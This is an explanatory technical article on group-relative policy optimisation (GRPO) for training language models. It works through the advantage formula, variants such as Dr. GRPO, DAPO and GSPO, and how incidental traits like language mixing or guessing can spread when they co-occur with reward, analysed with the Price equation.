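# How group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) can reinforce incidental behaviours such as language mixing

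## How GRPO turns a group of sampled answers into an update

Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning method for training large language models. For each training question, it samples several answers from the model, scores them, and makes answers above the group's average score more likely and answers below it less likely. Shao, Wang and colleagues introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (February 2024), as part of the Chinese company DeepSeek's work on a 7-billion-parameter model for mathematics. A year later DeepSeek used it for its reasoning models DeepSeek-R1-Zero and DeepSeek-R1, and other developers adopted it. Wolfe, in *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)*, calls it the most common algorithm for this kind of training, at least among open models.

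The training can also strengthen habits that nobody meant to reward. DeepSeek-R1-Zero occasionally mixed English and Chinese within one piece of reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the technical report on R1-Zero and R1, lists this fault alongside poor readability. Researchers have since described other habits that grew during reinforcement learning, including using unrequested formats, drifting from the user's language into English, and repeatedly using goblin metaphors. To judge whether the training method produced any of these habits, we first need to know how it uses an answer's score.

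### Policy, rollout and reward

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens written so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. The probability of a whole answer $y$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{|y|} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

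In reinforcement learning, this distribution over answers is called the policy, written $\pi$. The subscript $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and $|y|$ is the number of tokens in $y$. A rollout, or trajectory, is one complete sampled output. In a reasoning model, most of the rollout is chain of thought, the text in which the model works through the problem before it states a final answer. This text can be very long. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's rollouts could be up to 32,768 tokens for most of its training and up to 65,536 after that.

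The reward is a number assigned to a rollout. For the chat models of the early 2020s, developers usually obtained it from a reward model, a separate network trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program, which compares the final answer with a reference answer for mathematics problems and runs the submitted code against tests for coding problems. In the training that *DeepSeek-R1* describes, a correct mathematical answer received a reward of 1 and an incorrect one 0, and a second reward checked that the reasoning was between designated tags. Neither reward depended on the content of the reasoning or its language.

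GRPO does not require RLVR, although the two are usually used together. Shao and colleagues scored their answers with a reward model, and Wolfe warns that GRPO does not itself eliminate the reward model, contrary to common belief.

### Why training subtracts a baseline

The oldest way of learning from such rewards is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. Carrino, Sassella and colleagues (2026), in *Are Complicated Loss Functions Necessary for Teaching LLMs to Reason?*, give its central formula, here in the notation used above:

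$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\, R(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big]$$

$J$ is the expected reward and $R(y)$ is the reward of rollout $y$. Moving the parameters in the direction $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ makes that rollout more likely. REINFORCE moves them in this direction by an amount proportional to the reward, and averages these updates over rollouts.

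The formula is correct on average but very noisy in practice. Suppose every answer to a question earns either 10 or 11. Each sampled answer then gets a strong push towards higher probability, and the model learns to favour the better answers only from the small difference between pushes. With rewards of 1 and 0, wrong answers get no push, and a right answer gets the same push whether the model solves the question nearly always or almost never.

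Subtracting a baseline $b$ from the reward removes much of this noise and leaves the average direction as it was. The proof takes one line. The probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1 whatever the parameters are, so

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \sum_y \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0,$$

and $b$ times zero is still zero, provided that $b$ does not depend on the answer. The natural choice for $b$ is the reward one would expect on this question. The difference $R(y) - b$ then estimates the advantage, meaning how much better the rollout did than expected.

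Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which John Schulman and colleagues published in 2017 and which became the standard method for chat models, trains a second network to supply that expectation. This network, called the critic or value model, predicts at each token how much reward is still to come, given the answer so far. It is usually about as large as the policy and has to train alongside it. Wolfe estimates that training a model takes roughly 16 gigabytes of memory per billion parameters, compared with about 2 for running one, so training a second network requires much more memory.

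The critic's task is also hard. Shao and colleagues point out that the reward is usually given only at the last token, which makes it difficult to learn an accurate value for all the others. *DeepSeek-R1* adds that in long reasoning a model may revise or contradict what it wrote earlier, so a partial chain of thought is a poor guide to the final score.

GRPO does not use a critic. It samples several answers to the same question and uses their average reward as the baseline. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, calls the baseline free and notes that it automatically corrects for difficulty because all the answers share a prompt. A score of 1 counts for more on a question where most attempts failed than on one where most succeeded.

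Compared with PPO, GRPO saves compute and effort more than it improves results. In DeepSeek's own comparison on a competition mathematics benchmark, PPO with a common default setting did considerably worse than GRPO, but came close after the researchers tuned that setting.

### The advantage formula and the full objective

Take a question $q$ and a group of $G$ rollouts $o_1, \dots, o_G$ with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$. The advantage of rollout $i$ is

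$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

The numerator compares the rollout with its group. The denominator, the group's standard deviation, measures how widely the rewards spread, and dividing by it puts all questions on a common scale. Training then raises the GRPO objective of Shao and colleagues, which averages over the tokens of each rollout and then over the rollouts of the group:

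$$J_{\text{GRPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[ \frac{J_1 + \dots + J_G}{G} \right], \qquad J_i = \frac{1}{|o_i|} \sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|} \ell_{i,t}$$

The term for token $t$ of rollout $i$ is

$$\ell_{i,t} = \min\big( \rho_{i,t} \hat{A}_i,\; \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, \hat{A}_i \big) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

$$\text{where}\quad \rho_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t} \mid q, o_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_{i,t} \mid q, o_{i,<t})}$$

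- $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over training questions and over the groups sampled for them.
- $G$ is the group size. Shao and colleagues used 64, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training used 16.
- $|o_i|$ is the length of rollout $i$ in tokens. Dividing by it averages over the rollout's tokens, a choice that later turned out to affect answer length.
- $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy as it stood when it produced the group, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the ratio of a token's probability now to its probability then.
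- $\varepsilon$ sets how far that ratio may move before clipping sets in. A usual value is 0.2.
- $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model, usually the model from which reinforcement learning started, and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty for moving away from it.

The two comparison models are easy to confuse. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) explains that $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is at most a few updates behind the current policy, while $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed model used to keep the policy from drifting too far.

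$D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions lie. GRPO estimates it token by token as

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - 1,$$

which is zero where the two models agree and positive everywhere else. PPO subtracts its KL penalty from the reward at each token. GRPO puts the penalty directly into the objective, which keeps it out of the advantage.

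The penalty matters for incidental habits because it is the only part of the objective that resists a change in wording regardless of reward, but it is often weak. If training has doubled a token's probability from 0.2 to 0.4, the penalty pushes its log-probability back down with a weight of $\beta(1 - 0.5)$. This is 0.02 with the $\beta$ of 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* and 0.0005 with the 0.001 in *DeepSeek-R1*, while the advantages pushing the other way are typically around 1. These figures somewhat exaggerate the imbalance, since pushes from good and bad rollouts partly cancel and the penalty's push does not. But *DeepSeek-R1* also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, and a reference that is updated this way can slow a gradual change without keeping the model near its starting point.

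### One training step with eight rollouts

Suppose that the group size is eight and the question is a problem in algebra.

The current policy generates eight rollouts, each with a chain of thought and a final answer. A checker compares each final answer with the reference answer. The three rollouts that match receive a reward of 1, and the other five receive 0.

Next comes the normalisation. The mean reward is 3/8, or 0.375. For rewards of 1 and 0 the standard deviation has a simple form, which Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, use throughout: with $k$ correct answers out of $G$ it equals $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$. Here that is $\sqrt{15}/8$, or 0.484. Each correct rollout therefore gets an advantage of (1 − 0.375)/0.484 = +1.29, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.375)/0.484 = −0.77. The three positive values and the five negative ones add up to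 zero, as they must. (Some code gives slightly smaller numbers, +1.21 and −0.72, because the standard deviation function in the PyTorch library divides by $G-1$ by default.)

The same arithmetic for other results shows how much a rollout's weight depends on its companions:

| Correct out of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
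| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 0.484 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

In a group of eight answers, a single success gets seven times the weight that each success gets when only one answer fails. That weight applies to everything in the successful answer, including incidental behaviour.

GRPO then assigns each rollout's advantage to every token in it. Each token in the three correct answers gets a weight of +1.29, and each token in the five wrong answers gets −0.77. Raising the objective makes the tokens in the correct answers more probable in their contexts and those in the wrong answers less probable.

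Clipping limits how far one batch of rollouts can shift a token's probability. At the first update, $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ are the same model, so every ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect. Developers often reuse a batch for several updates, and the ratios then move away from 1. A token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the gradient once its probability rises above $1+\varepsilon$ times the old value, and a token with a negative advantage stops once its probability falls below $1-\varepsilon$ times the old value. If the probability has moved in the wrong direction (down for a positive advantage, up for a negative one), the minimum in the formula selects the unclipped term, so the token keeps its full gradient.

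*DAPO* (2025), a paper from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, uses two examples to show that clipping restricts rare tokens most. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.2, a token with probability 0.01 can rise to about 0.012 before its gradient vanishes. For a token at 0.9, the limit would be 1.08, which has no effect because a probability cannot exceed 1. Clipping slows the rise of a rare token but does not cap its total rise over training, because the old policy resets with each new batch. Ten rises of 20 per cent in a row take a token from 0.01 to about 0.06. Not all runs clip tightly, either. Shao and colleagues made a single update per batch, so their ratios stayed at 1 and clipping had no effect. The first reinforcement learning stage of DeepSeek-R1 used an $\varepsilon$ of 10, which allowed a probability to grow elevenfold before it was clipped.

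Finally, the optimiser averages the gradients over all the questions in the batch and updates the parameters. Each step of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training covered 32 questions with 16 rollouts each, and the run lasted 10,400 steps. The updated model generates the next groups of answers, so any shift in how it writes affects the answers the next step selects from.

Bay and Yearick compress the whole calculation for one question into a single expression. With rewards of 1 and 0, and leaving aside clipping, the KL term and the division by length, the update equals

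$$g = \sigma\,(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-)$$

where $\sigma$ is the group's standard deviation, $\bar{s}_+$ is the average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ over the correct rollouts and $\bar{s}_-$ the average over the wrong ones. In the example the multiplier is 0.484. The direction is simply the contrast between the rollouts that succeeded and those that failed, in every respect in which the two sets differ.

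### Groups in which all rewards are equal

If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every numerator is 0. The standard deviation is also 0, so implementations either set the advantages to 0 by rule or add a tiny constant to the denominator, which gives the same result. *ExTra* (2026) proves that the reward-driven part of the objective then has no gradient, and that only the KL penalty, if there is one, still acts on the model.

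Groups in which every answer is right or every answer is wrong are common. If the model solves a question with probability $p$, the chance of such a group among $G$ rollouts is $p^G + (1-p)^G$. For eight rollouts, that is under 1 per cent when $p$ is one half, but 66 per cent when $p$ is 0.05. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to the recorded solve rates of 215,608 problems in the Big-Math collection and found that 44 per cent of groups of eight would be all right or all wrong.

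A question that the model always or never solves therefore has no effect on how it words its answers. Habits of wording are reinforced through questions that it solves only some of the time. A second reward can change this. When a format score is added to the accuracy score, as in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training, eight correct answers may still differ in total reward, and the update then favours those with higher format scores.

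### One advantage for every token

In the example, the reward is given for the final answer, but GRPO applies the weight of +1.29 to every token before it as well. A correct rollout of 5,000 tokens may contain the decisive step, a wrong turn and its correction, some repetition and a sentence in another language, and all of them get the same advantage. *Environments as Scaffold* (2026) describes this mismatch, in which GRPO clips and weights each token independently "while the reward signal remains trajectory-level".

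Tokens with equal advantages can still change by different amounts, because the gradient also depends on how certain the model was. If the model gave a token a probability of 0.99, the push on that token's raw score is the advantage times 0.01, and if it gave 0.3, the push is the advantage times 0.7. Most of the learning therefore happens where the text could easily have gone another way, whether or not the choice made there helped to solve the problem.

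Shao and colleagues also tried process supervision, which can assign credit more finely within an answer. A reward model scores each reasoning step, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised rewards for the steps that end at or after that token. This requires a model that can grade individual steps, and Wolfe notes that most implementations use only the outcome reward.

### What later variants keep and drop

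Few current systems run GRPO exactly in its original form, and three variants from 2025 account for most of the changes. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right", in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. DAPO comes from the ByteDance and Tsinghua paper. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), of Alibaba's Qwen team, introduced GSPO in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* and report using it for the Qwen3 series.

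| Method | Subtracts group mean | Divides by standard deviation | Clipping | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | yes | yes | per token, same range up and down | yes |
| Dr. GRPO | yes | no | per token, same range up and down | no |
| DAPO | yes | yes | per token, 0.2 down and 0.28 up | no |
| GSPO | yes | yes | per whole rollout | left out of the published formula |

Liu and colleagues remove the divisions by standard deviation and rollout length, which they say both bias training. In the eight-rollout example, the advantages become +0.625 and −0.375. They also drop the KL term, arguing that its main purpose is to keep the policy in the region where a learned reward model is accurate, and that a rule-based checker's accuracy isn't limited to such a region.

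*DAPO* drops the KL term for a different reason, which is that a model learning long reasoning will move far from its starting point anyway. It also discards unanimous groups and samples replacements, and it averages the loss over all the tokens in a group, so long rollouts count for more. These and other changes raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 30 under plain GRPO to 50.

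Zheng and colleagues argue that the ratio and the clipping should apply to the whole answer, as the reward does, rather than to each token. They blame the token-level version for training runs that collapsed and could not be recovered. They may be only partly right. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) compared versions of their method, GSPO, with and without the sequence-level ratio as a weight and found nearly identical learning curves, which suggests that the benefit comes from the clipping.

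Implementations in 2026 differ in which parts of GRPO they keep. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a report on a model for science and mathematics questions, describes a version that omits the KL term and the standard deviation and uses DAPO's uneven clipping. Its developers dropped the KL term because a reference model would not fit in the memory of their two GPUs. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also omits the standard deviation, while the paper on small search agents keeps both the standard deviation and the KL penalty. Wolfe observes in *GRPO++* that developers of reasoning models often leave out the KL term. Doing so removes the only direct restraint on changes of style.

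All these versions still sample a group of answers for each question, subtract the group's mean reward, and give each rollout a single advantage when the reward is for the outcome. Carrino and colleagues tested which parts of GRPO matter by training three models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters on 1,800 school mathematics problems, with eight rollouts per problem. The smallest model averaged 19.8 per cent on five English-language mathematics benchmarks before this training and 25.6 after GRPO. Without the ratio and the clipping, it reached 26.5. With negative advantages set to zero, it scored 17.0, which was lower than before training. The other two models scored only 0.3 to 1.6 points lower with that change than with GRPO, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Still, in these small models, the negative advantages on failed rollouts seem to contribute to learning, and they also apply to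 every token of those rollouts.

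## Why behaviours that accompany high advantage become more common

GRPO makes the tokens of a successful rollout more probable and those of a failed one less probable. If a behaviour appears equally often in successes and failures, the increases and decreases in its probability roughly cancel. If it appears more often in successes, the increases outweigh the decreases and the behaviour becomes more common, even if it had nothing to do with the success. How fast this happens depends on the covariance between the behaviour and success, which measures how far the two rise and fall together.

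### The change in a trait rate is a covariance

Take one prompt, and let $s(y)$ be 1 if rollout $y$ has the trait in question and 0 if it does not. For language mixing, $s(y)$ is 1 when the chain of thought uses two or more languages. The trait rate $T$ is the average of $s$ under the current policy $\pi$:

$$T = \sum_y \pi(y)\, s(y) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[s]$$

An update replaces $\pi$ with a new policy $\pi'$. Let $\omega(y) = \pi'(y)/\pi(y)$ be the factor by which the update multiplies the probability of rollout $y$. A rollout with $\omega = 1.1$ has become 10 per cent more likely. Under the old policy these factors average exactly 1, because the new probabilities must again add up to 1. The new trait rate is

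$$T' = \sum_y \pi'(y)\, s(y) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, \omega(y)\, s(y) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\omega s]$$

and subtracting the old rate gives

$$T' - T = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\omega s] - \mathbb{E}_\pi[\omega]\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[s] = \operatorname{Cov}_\pi(\omega, s).$$

This result is exact, and it does not depend on how the update came about. To bring in the advantage, we have to assume something about how $\omega$ depends on it. The simplest assumption is that the update multiplies each rollout's probability by $\exp(\eta \hat{A})$, where $\eta$ is a step size, and then rescales so that the total is 1. For small steps $\omega$ is then close to $1 + \eta\hat{A}$, and the change becomes

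$$T' - T \approx \eta \operatorname{Cov}_\pi(\hat{A}, s) = \eta\, T(1-T)\, \frac{p_1 - p_0}{\sigma}.$$

The last form holds when rewards are either 1 or 0. Here $p_1$ is the share of correct answers among rollouts with the trait, $p_0$ is the share among those without it, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The trait becomes more common if $p_1$ is higher than $p_0$ and less common if it is lower. The factor $T(1-T)$ is largest when half the rollouts have the trait and is zero when all or none do.

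### Language mixing in the eight-rollout example

Suppose that four of the eight answers to the algebra problem mix English and Chinese. Two of these are correct, and so is one of the four answers in a single language. Correct answers had an advantage of +1.29 and wrong ones −0.77, so the averages are:

| Rollouts | Correct | Wrong | Mean advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed languages | 2 | 2 | +0.26 |
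| One language | 1 | 3 | −0.26 |

Half the rollouts have the trait and the overall mean advantage is zero, so the covariance between advantage and trait is 0.5 × 0.26, or 0.13.

With a step size of 0.1, the update multiplies the probability of each correct rollout by $\exp(0.129)$, or 1.138, and that of each wrong one by $\exp(-0.077)$, or 0.925. If each rollout started with a weight of 1, the four mixed ones now weigh 4.13 together and the other four 3.91, so mixing has risen from 50 to 51.3 per cent. The approximate formula also gives a rise of 0.1 × 0.13, or 1.3 percentage points.

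Each update changes little, but the changes compound. If mixed-language answers continued to be right half the time and other answers a quarter of the time, each update would raise the odds of mixing by about 5 per cent, and after 50 updates about 93 per cent of rollouts would mix languages.

That figure depends on the accuracy gap lasting. If training used only these eight answers repeatedly, all the probability would end up on the three correct ones. Two of those three mix languages, so mixing would level off at 67 per cent, because the advantages are zero once every answer is correct. To reach 93 per cent, training has to keep including questions that the model sometimes gets wrong and on which mixed-language answers are more often correct.

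The calculation also simplifies by using an arbitrary step size and treating eight samples as all the answers the model could give. It multiplies each rollout's probability by a factor that depends only on its advantage, whereas a real update changes shared parameters token by token. The gap of two correct answers to one is not evidence that mixing accompanies success, because three correct answers cannot be split evenly between two sets. Only an average over many questions can separate a real association from chance.

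### The Price equation

George Price published a more general form of this result in 1970, to describe how natural selection changes the average of a trait from one generation to the next. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, arrived at the same equation for language models. Their population consists of prompt–answer pairs, and a training step changes how common each pair is. They also allow the trait score of a given answer to change during the update, by an amount $\Delta s$:

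$$\Delta T = \underbrace{\operatorname{Cov}(\omega, s)}_{\text{selection}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\omega\, \Delta s]}_{\text{transmission}}$$

The selection term covers changes in how often each answer occurs, and the transmission term covers changes in the score of the same answer. Whether an answer mixes languages depends only on its text, not on which version of the model wrote it. The same is true of its length, format and choice of words, so for all these traits $\Delta s$ is zero and only selection remains. Transmission matters for traits inside the network, such as how strongly an internal feature responds to a text, because an update can change the response to the same text.

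Soubki and colleagues draw a comparison with animal breeding. Starting in 1959, the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred silver foxes, selecting only for tameness. Within a few generations the foxes also had floppy ears, curled tails and spotted coats.

### A simulation in which the reward ignores the trait

Before turning to small language models, Soubki and colleagues tried the equation on a policy simple enough to calculate exactly, a table of 512 prompts with 16 possible answers each, or 8,192 prompt-answer pairs. They gave each pair a hidden quality, drawn from a normal distribution, which alone determined the chance that the answer would earn a reward of 1. They then marked some of the pairs as having a trait that did not itself affect the reward. One setting controlled how common the trait was, and another, $\gamma$, controlled how strongly it was associated with quality.

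All 16 answers to a prompt started equally likely. Each GRPO update sampled 64 prompts and eight answers to each, and each run had 2,000 updates, without clipping or a KL penalty. The trait became more common when $\gamma$ was positive and less common when it was negative. It could not become more common when no pair had it.

The researchers kept the same qualities and reward probabilities throughout, so the average reward followed the same course for every value of $\gamma$. The differences in the trait's course can therefore only come from how common it was and how it correlated with quality. This is good evidence that rewarding one property can spread another, at least in a policy of this kind. But the table lacks an essential feature of language models, in which an update for one prompt also affects others. Each prompt in the table has its own row, and the simulation works because 2,000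 updates visit every prompt about 250 times.

### When a trait can spread

A trait can spread in this way only if some answers to a prompt have it and others don't. The factors $\omega$ average 1 for every prompt separately, so the covariance over a whole training set is the average of the covariances within each prompt, and differences between prompts add nothing to it. If a model always mixes languages on easy questions and never on hard ones, mixing correlates with correct answers across all its rollouts. But within each group, either every answer mixes languages or none does, so selection can't favour mixing. Pooled training data can therefore show a correlation between language and accuracy even when this selection effect is absent.

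The trait must also accompany higher advantage among answers to the same prompt. It may do so because it helps, as when a model checks its work and so makes fewer mistakes. Or the same cause may produce both the trait and the success, as quality did in the simulation. The covariance is the same in both cases. Soubki and colleagues use "hitchhiker" for both, because their definition only requires that the reward does not explicitly target the trait. To call language mixing incidental in the narrower sense, one must also show that it does not help the model reason.

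Finally, the change must carry over to other prompts. A neural network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so raising the probability of a Chinese phrase in one proof can raise it in another. The covariance on the training prompts does not determine how much carries over, so this has to be measured. For language models, Soubki and colleagues therefore calculate the covariance on separate evaluation prompts, where $\omega$ already includes whatever has carried over.

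### Credit within a rollout

All the tokens in a rollout share one advantage, so a Chinese sentence written just after the key step of a successful proof gets the same advantage of +1.29 as the step itself. Chinese sentences in unsuccessful rollouts get negative advantages in the same way. Averaged over many rollouts, the updates therefore favour Chinese if it tends to accompany high advantage, even though GRPO does not reward it directly.

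Consider all the rollouts that reach this point with the same text behind them, and suppose that three quarters of them will end in a correct answer whether the next sentence is Chinese or English. The Chinese and English continuations then have the same average advantage. The argument that allows training to subtract a baseline applies here as well: a weight that does not depend on the choice adds nothing to the average gradient. At this point in the text, the expected push towards Chinese is zero. (This is exact for plain REINFORCE. Clipping and GRPO's division by length can disturb it.)

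Mixing can still become more common, because the update favours the reasoning that precedes a switch. If the model tends to switch languages after a good idea, and training makes good ideas more frequent, it will switch more often even if its tendency to switch after a given text stays the same. To test whether that tendency has changed, one can give the model from before and after training the same half-finished chain of thought and compare how often each continues in another language. If the trained model switches more often, either switching helped or the change came from sampling noise, training on other texts, or a bias in the loss.

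Sampling noise is large in practice. Long rollouts in the same group rarely share most of their text, so a single update pushes the model towards whatever language the correct answers happened to use. These pushes cancel out only over many updates.

### Lucky guesses

Some of the noise comes from answers that were right by luck. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (Wang, Basu and colleagues, 2026) points out that GRPO gives a lucky guess the same advantage as a reasoned solution. On a question with four options, random guessing produces about four correct answers in a group of 16. If only one of the 16 answers is correct, it gets an advantage of 3.87, even if it was a guess.

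If the model solves a question by reasoning with probability $p_r$ and otherwise guesses among $k$ options, the share of its correct answers that owe their success to reasoning is

$$\frac{p_r}{p_r + (1-p_r)/k}.$$

When $p_r$ is 0.1 and there are four options, this is 31 per cent. The other 69 per cent of correct answers are lucky.

Wang and colleagues argue that such rewards mislead the model into guessing. With guessing as the trait, the covariance gives a more exact condition, which is that guessing becomes more common on a given question only when guesses succeed more often than attempts to reason. Where reasoning finds the right option 60 per cent of the time, guessing becomes less common, even though every lucky guess gets a positive advantage. It becomes more common on questions that are too hard for the model, where long attempts nearly always fail and a quick guess is sometimes right.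 GRPO's division by the standard deviation gives extra weight to those questions, so Wang and colleagues' concern has some basis.

It is less clear how much this matters for ordinary mathematics problems. Wang and colleagues sorted the roughly 7,400 usable problems in MATH, a common training set, by the form of the answer, and classified 56 per cent as having a limited range of possible answers. But that category includes problems whose answer is a whole number between −100 and 100, where a random guess succeeds about one time in 200. They estimate that a random guess has a better than 1 per cent chance of being right on only a quarter of the problems, and would be right about 1.5 per cent of the time across the whole set. A model guesses better than that because it can favour likely numbers.

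Their remedy, SignBalance, gives all correct answers the same weight however rare they are, and scales the weight of the wrong ones so that the two sides balance. They trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on MATH with groups of 16. On four benchmarks where the answer comes from a small set, SignBalance averaged 43.1 per cent and GRPO 38.5. On four with open answers, the two methods were nearly equal. But DAPO, which keeps the division by standard deviation, reached 42.8 on the small-set benchmarks. Dr. GRPO drops that division, which cuts the weight of a lone success in 16 from 3.87 to 1.88 times that of a success in a group with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, and it did no better than GRPO. The results therefore only weakly support the idea that the size of the advantage was the problem, and accuracy scores do not show how often a model guesses.

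For a trait such as language mixing, lucky guesses mostly add noise. If the only correct answer in a group is a guess that happens to mix two languages, every token in that answer gets a weight of 3.87. The next lucky guess may be in English alone, and the effects should even out over a long training run, unless an early lucky guess changes what the model samples later.

### Why the starting rate matters

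A behaviour has to appear in the samples before GRPO can reinforce it. If one rollout in a thousand mixes languages, a group of 16 has less than a 2 per cent chance of containing one, and the factor $T(1-T)$ is 250 times smaller than when half of rollouts do. With the accuracy gap from the worked example, mixing would take about 120 updates to rise from 0.1 to 50 per cent, but only 50 more to reach 93 per cent. A behaviour may therefore seem to appear suddenly midway through training, even though the pressure on it has hardly changed.

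Multiplying by $\exp(\eta\hat{A})$ leaves out a further effect. Geodesic, a research group that studies how a model's properties before reinforcement learning affect the outcome, analysed a toy policy with three actions, two of which earn the same high reward. The policy has one adjustable score per action and converts these scores into probabilities, much as a language model does with tokens. The gradient on each score is the action's advantage times its current probability.

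Suppose that a model solves a problem in mixed languages 30 per cent of the time, solves it in English 10 per cent of the time, and otherwise fails. With rewards of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and no division by the standard deviation, both solutions have an advantage of 0.6. However, the score for the mixed solution rises in proportion to 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, and the score for the English one in proportion to 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. Simple reweighting would keep the two solutions at three to one, so mixing would end at 75 per cent. Under the toy model's gradient, the ratio keeps growing until the mixed solution takes over, even though both solutions earn the same reward. Geodesic proves that the ratio grows in this way whenever one of two equally good best actions starts out more likely and a worse action is also available.

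Chance can have the same effect. In 20 simulated runs that started with the two good actions equally likely, random early samples pushed some runs towards one action and some towards the other. The runs ended further apart when Geodesic used small batches and large steps. Two training runs with the same reward and the same initial model could therefore end with different stylistic habits.

Training can even favour an action that was more common at the start over one with a higher reward for a while. In another version of the toy model, one action had an average reward of 0.8 and another had an average reward of 1. When the better action was rare at the start, the policy first learned the worse one and moved to the better one only with further training.

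Geodesic stresses that these toy models do not prove what happens in language models, and that the exact behaviour depends on how the policy turns scores into probabilities. This matters for incidental traits because the toy model gives each complete solution a single score, so language and correctness are not scored separately. If a model instead used separate parameters to choose the language, and that choice did not affect success, the expected update to those parameters would be zero, whatever the initial rate of each choice. Real networks are somewhere between these extremes.

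### What a good fit can establish

Soubki and colleagues report that the Price equation closely matches how the measured traits change over time, in the simulation and in their experiments with small language models. For a trait of the output, the equation has to match, because the factor $\omega$ compares the model after the update with the model before it, and the derivation above used only the definition of an average. The equation would fit just as well if the rewards were random, or if the update came from ordinary training on example texts.

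A close fit does show that the measurements are sound. Researchers cannot list all of a language model's possible answers, so they have to estimate the covariance from samples. Soubki and colleagues tested how many samples that takes in the tabular simulation, where the true value is known. With 64 or more per update, the estimated total change in the trait rate ended within about half a percentage point of the true value, but with fewer it was off by as much as 2.4 points.

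Their definition of a hitchhiker has the same limitation. They call an untargeted trait a hitchhiker over a stretch of training if its selection term, averaged over the updates, is not zero. For traits of the output, the selection terms add up to the total change in the trait rate, so any untargeted trait that has become more or less common qualifies, whatever the cause. To show that advantage weighting was responsible, one needs the covariance between the trait and the advantage, measured before the update, or, better, an experiment that changes only their association. The strongest evidence in the simulation comes from such an experiment, in which the trait took different courses under different values of $\gamma$. The match between the curves is weaker evidence.

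The equation also cannot forecast training by itself, because $\omega$ can be calculated only once the updated model exists. Soubki and colleagues therefore describe it as an accounting mechanism. Predicting a whole run requires a further assumption about how the policy and its covariances will change. The figure of 93 per cent after 50 updates, for example, relied on the assumption that the accuracy gap would stay the same.

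*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research with OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, examines which pressures in training make a trait more common. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring these pressures, and tests it on different models and training pipelines. The paper argues that debates about how trait rates change have relied mainly on qualitative arguments, and that measurements would give the two sides something in common to test. The Price equation splits the total change between two versions of a model into selection and transmission, but a positive selection term can have many causes. Apollo Research wants to identify the pressures behind the change, so that developers can deal with the source of an unwanted trait.

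### What is peculiar to GRPO

Most of this section applies to any method that makes higher-scoring answers more likely. The exact covariance holds for any update. Subtracting a baseline that is the same for all answers to a prompt does not change the covariance between reward and trait within that prompt, so plain REINFORCE has the same average tendency to spread a trait that accompanies success. Geodesic's sampled simulations used REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which compares each answer with the average of the others in its group. Apart from a constant factor, RLOO is equivalent to GRPO with one update per batch and no division by the standard deviation. Geodesic expects similar behaviour from other policy-gradient methods.

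Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much weight GRPO gives each question. An accuracy gap of a given size changes a trait's frequency about twice as fast on a question that the model solves once in 16 attempts as on one that it solves half the time. At a comparable overall step size, GRPO will therefore spread language mixing faster than Dr. GRPO if mixed-language answers do better mainly on hard questions, and more slowly if they do better mainly on questions of middling difficulty.

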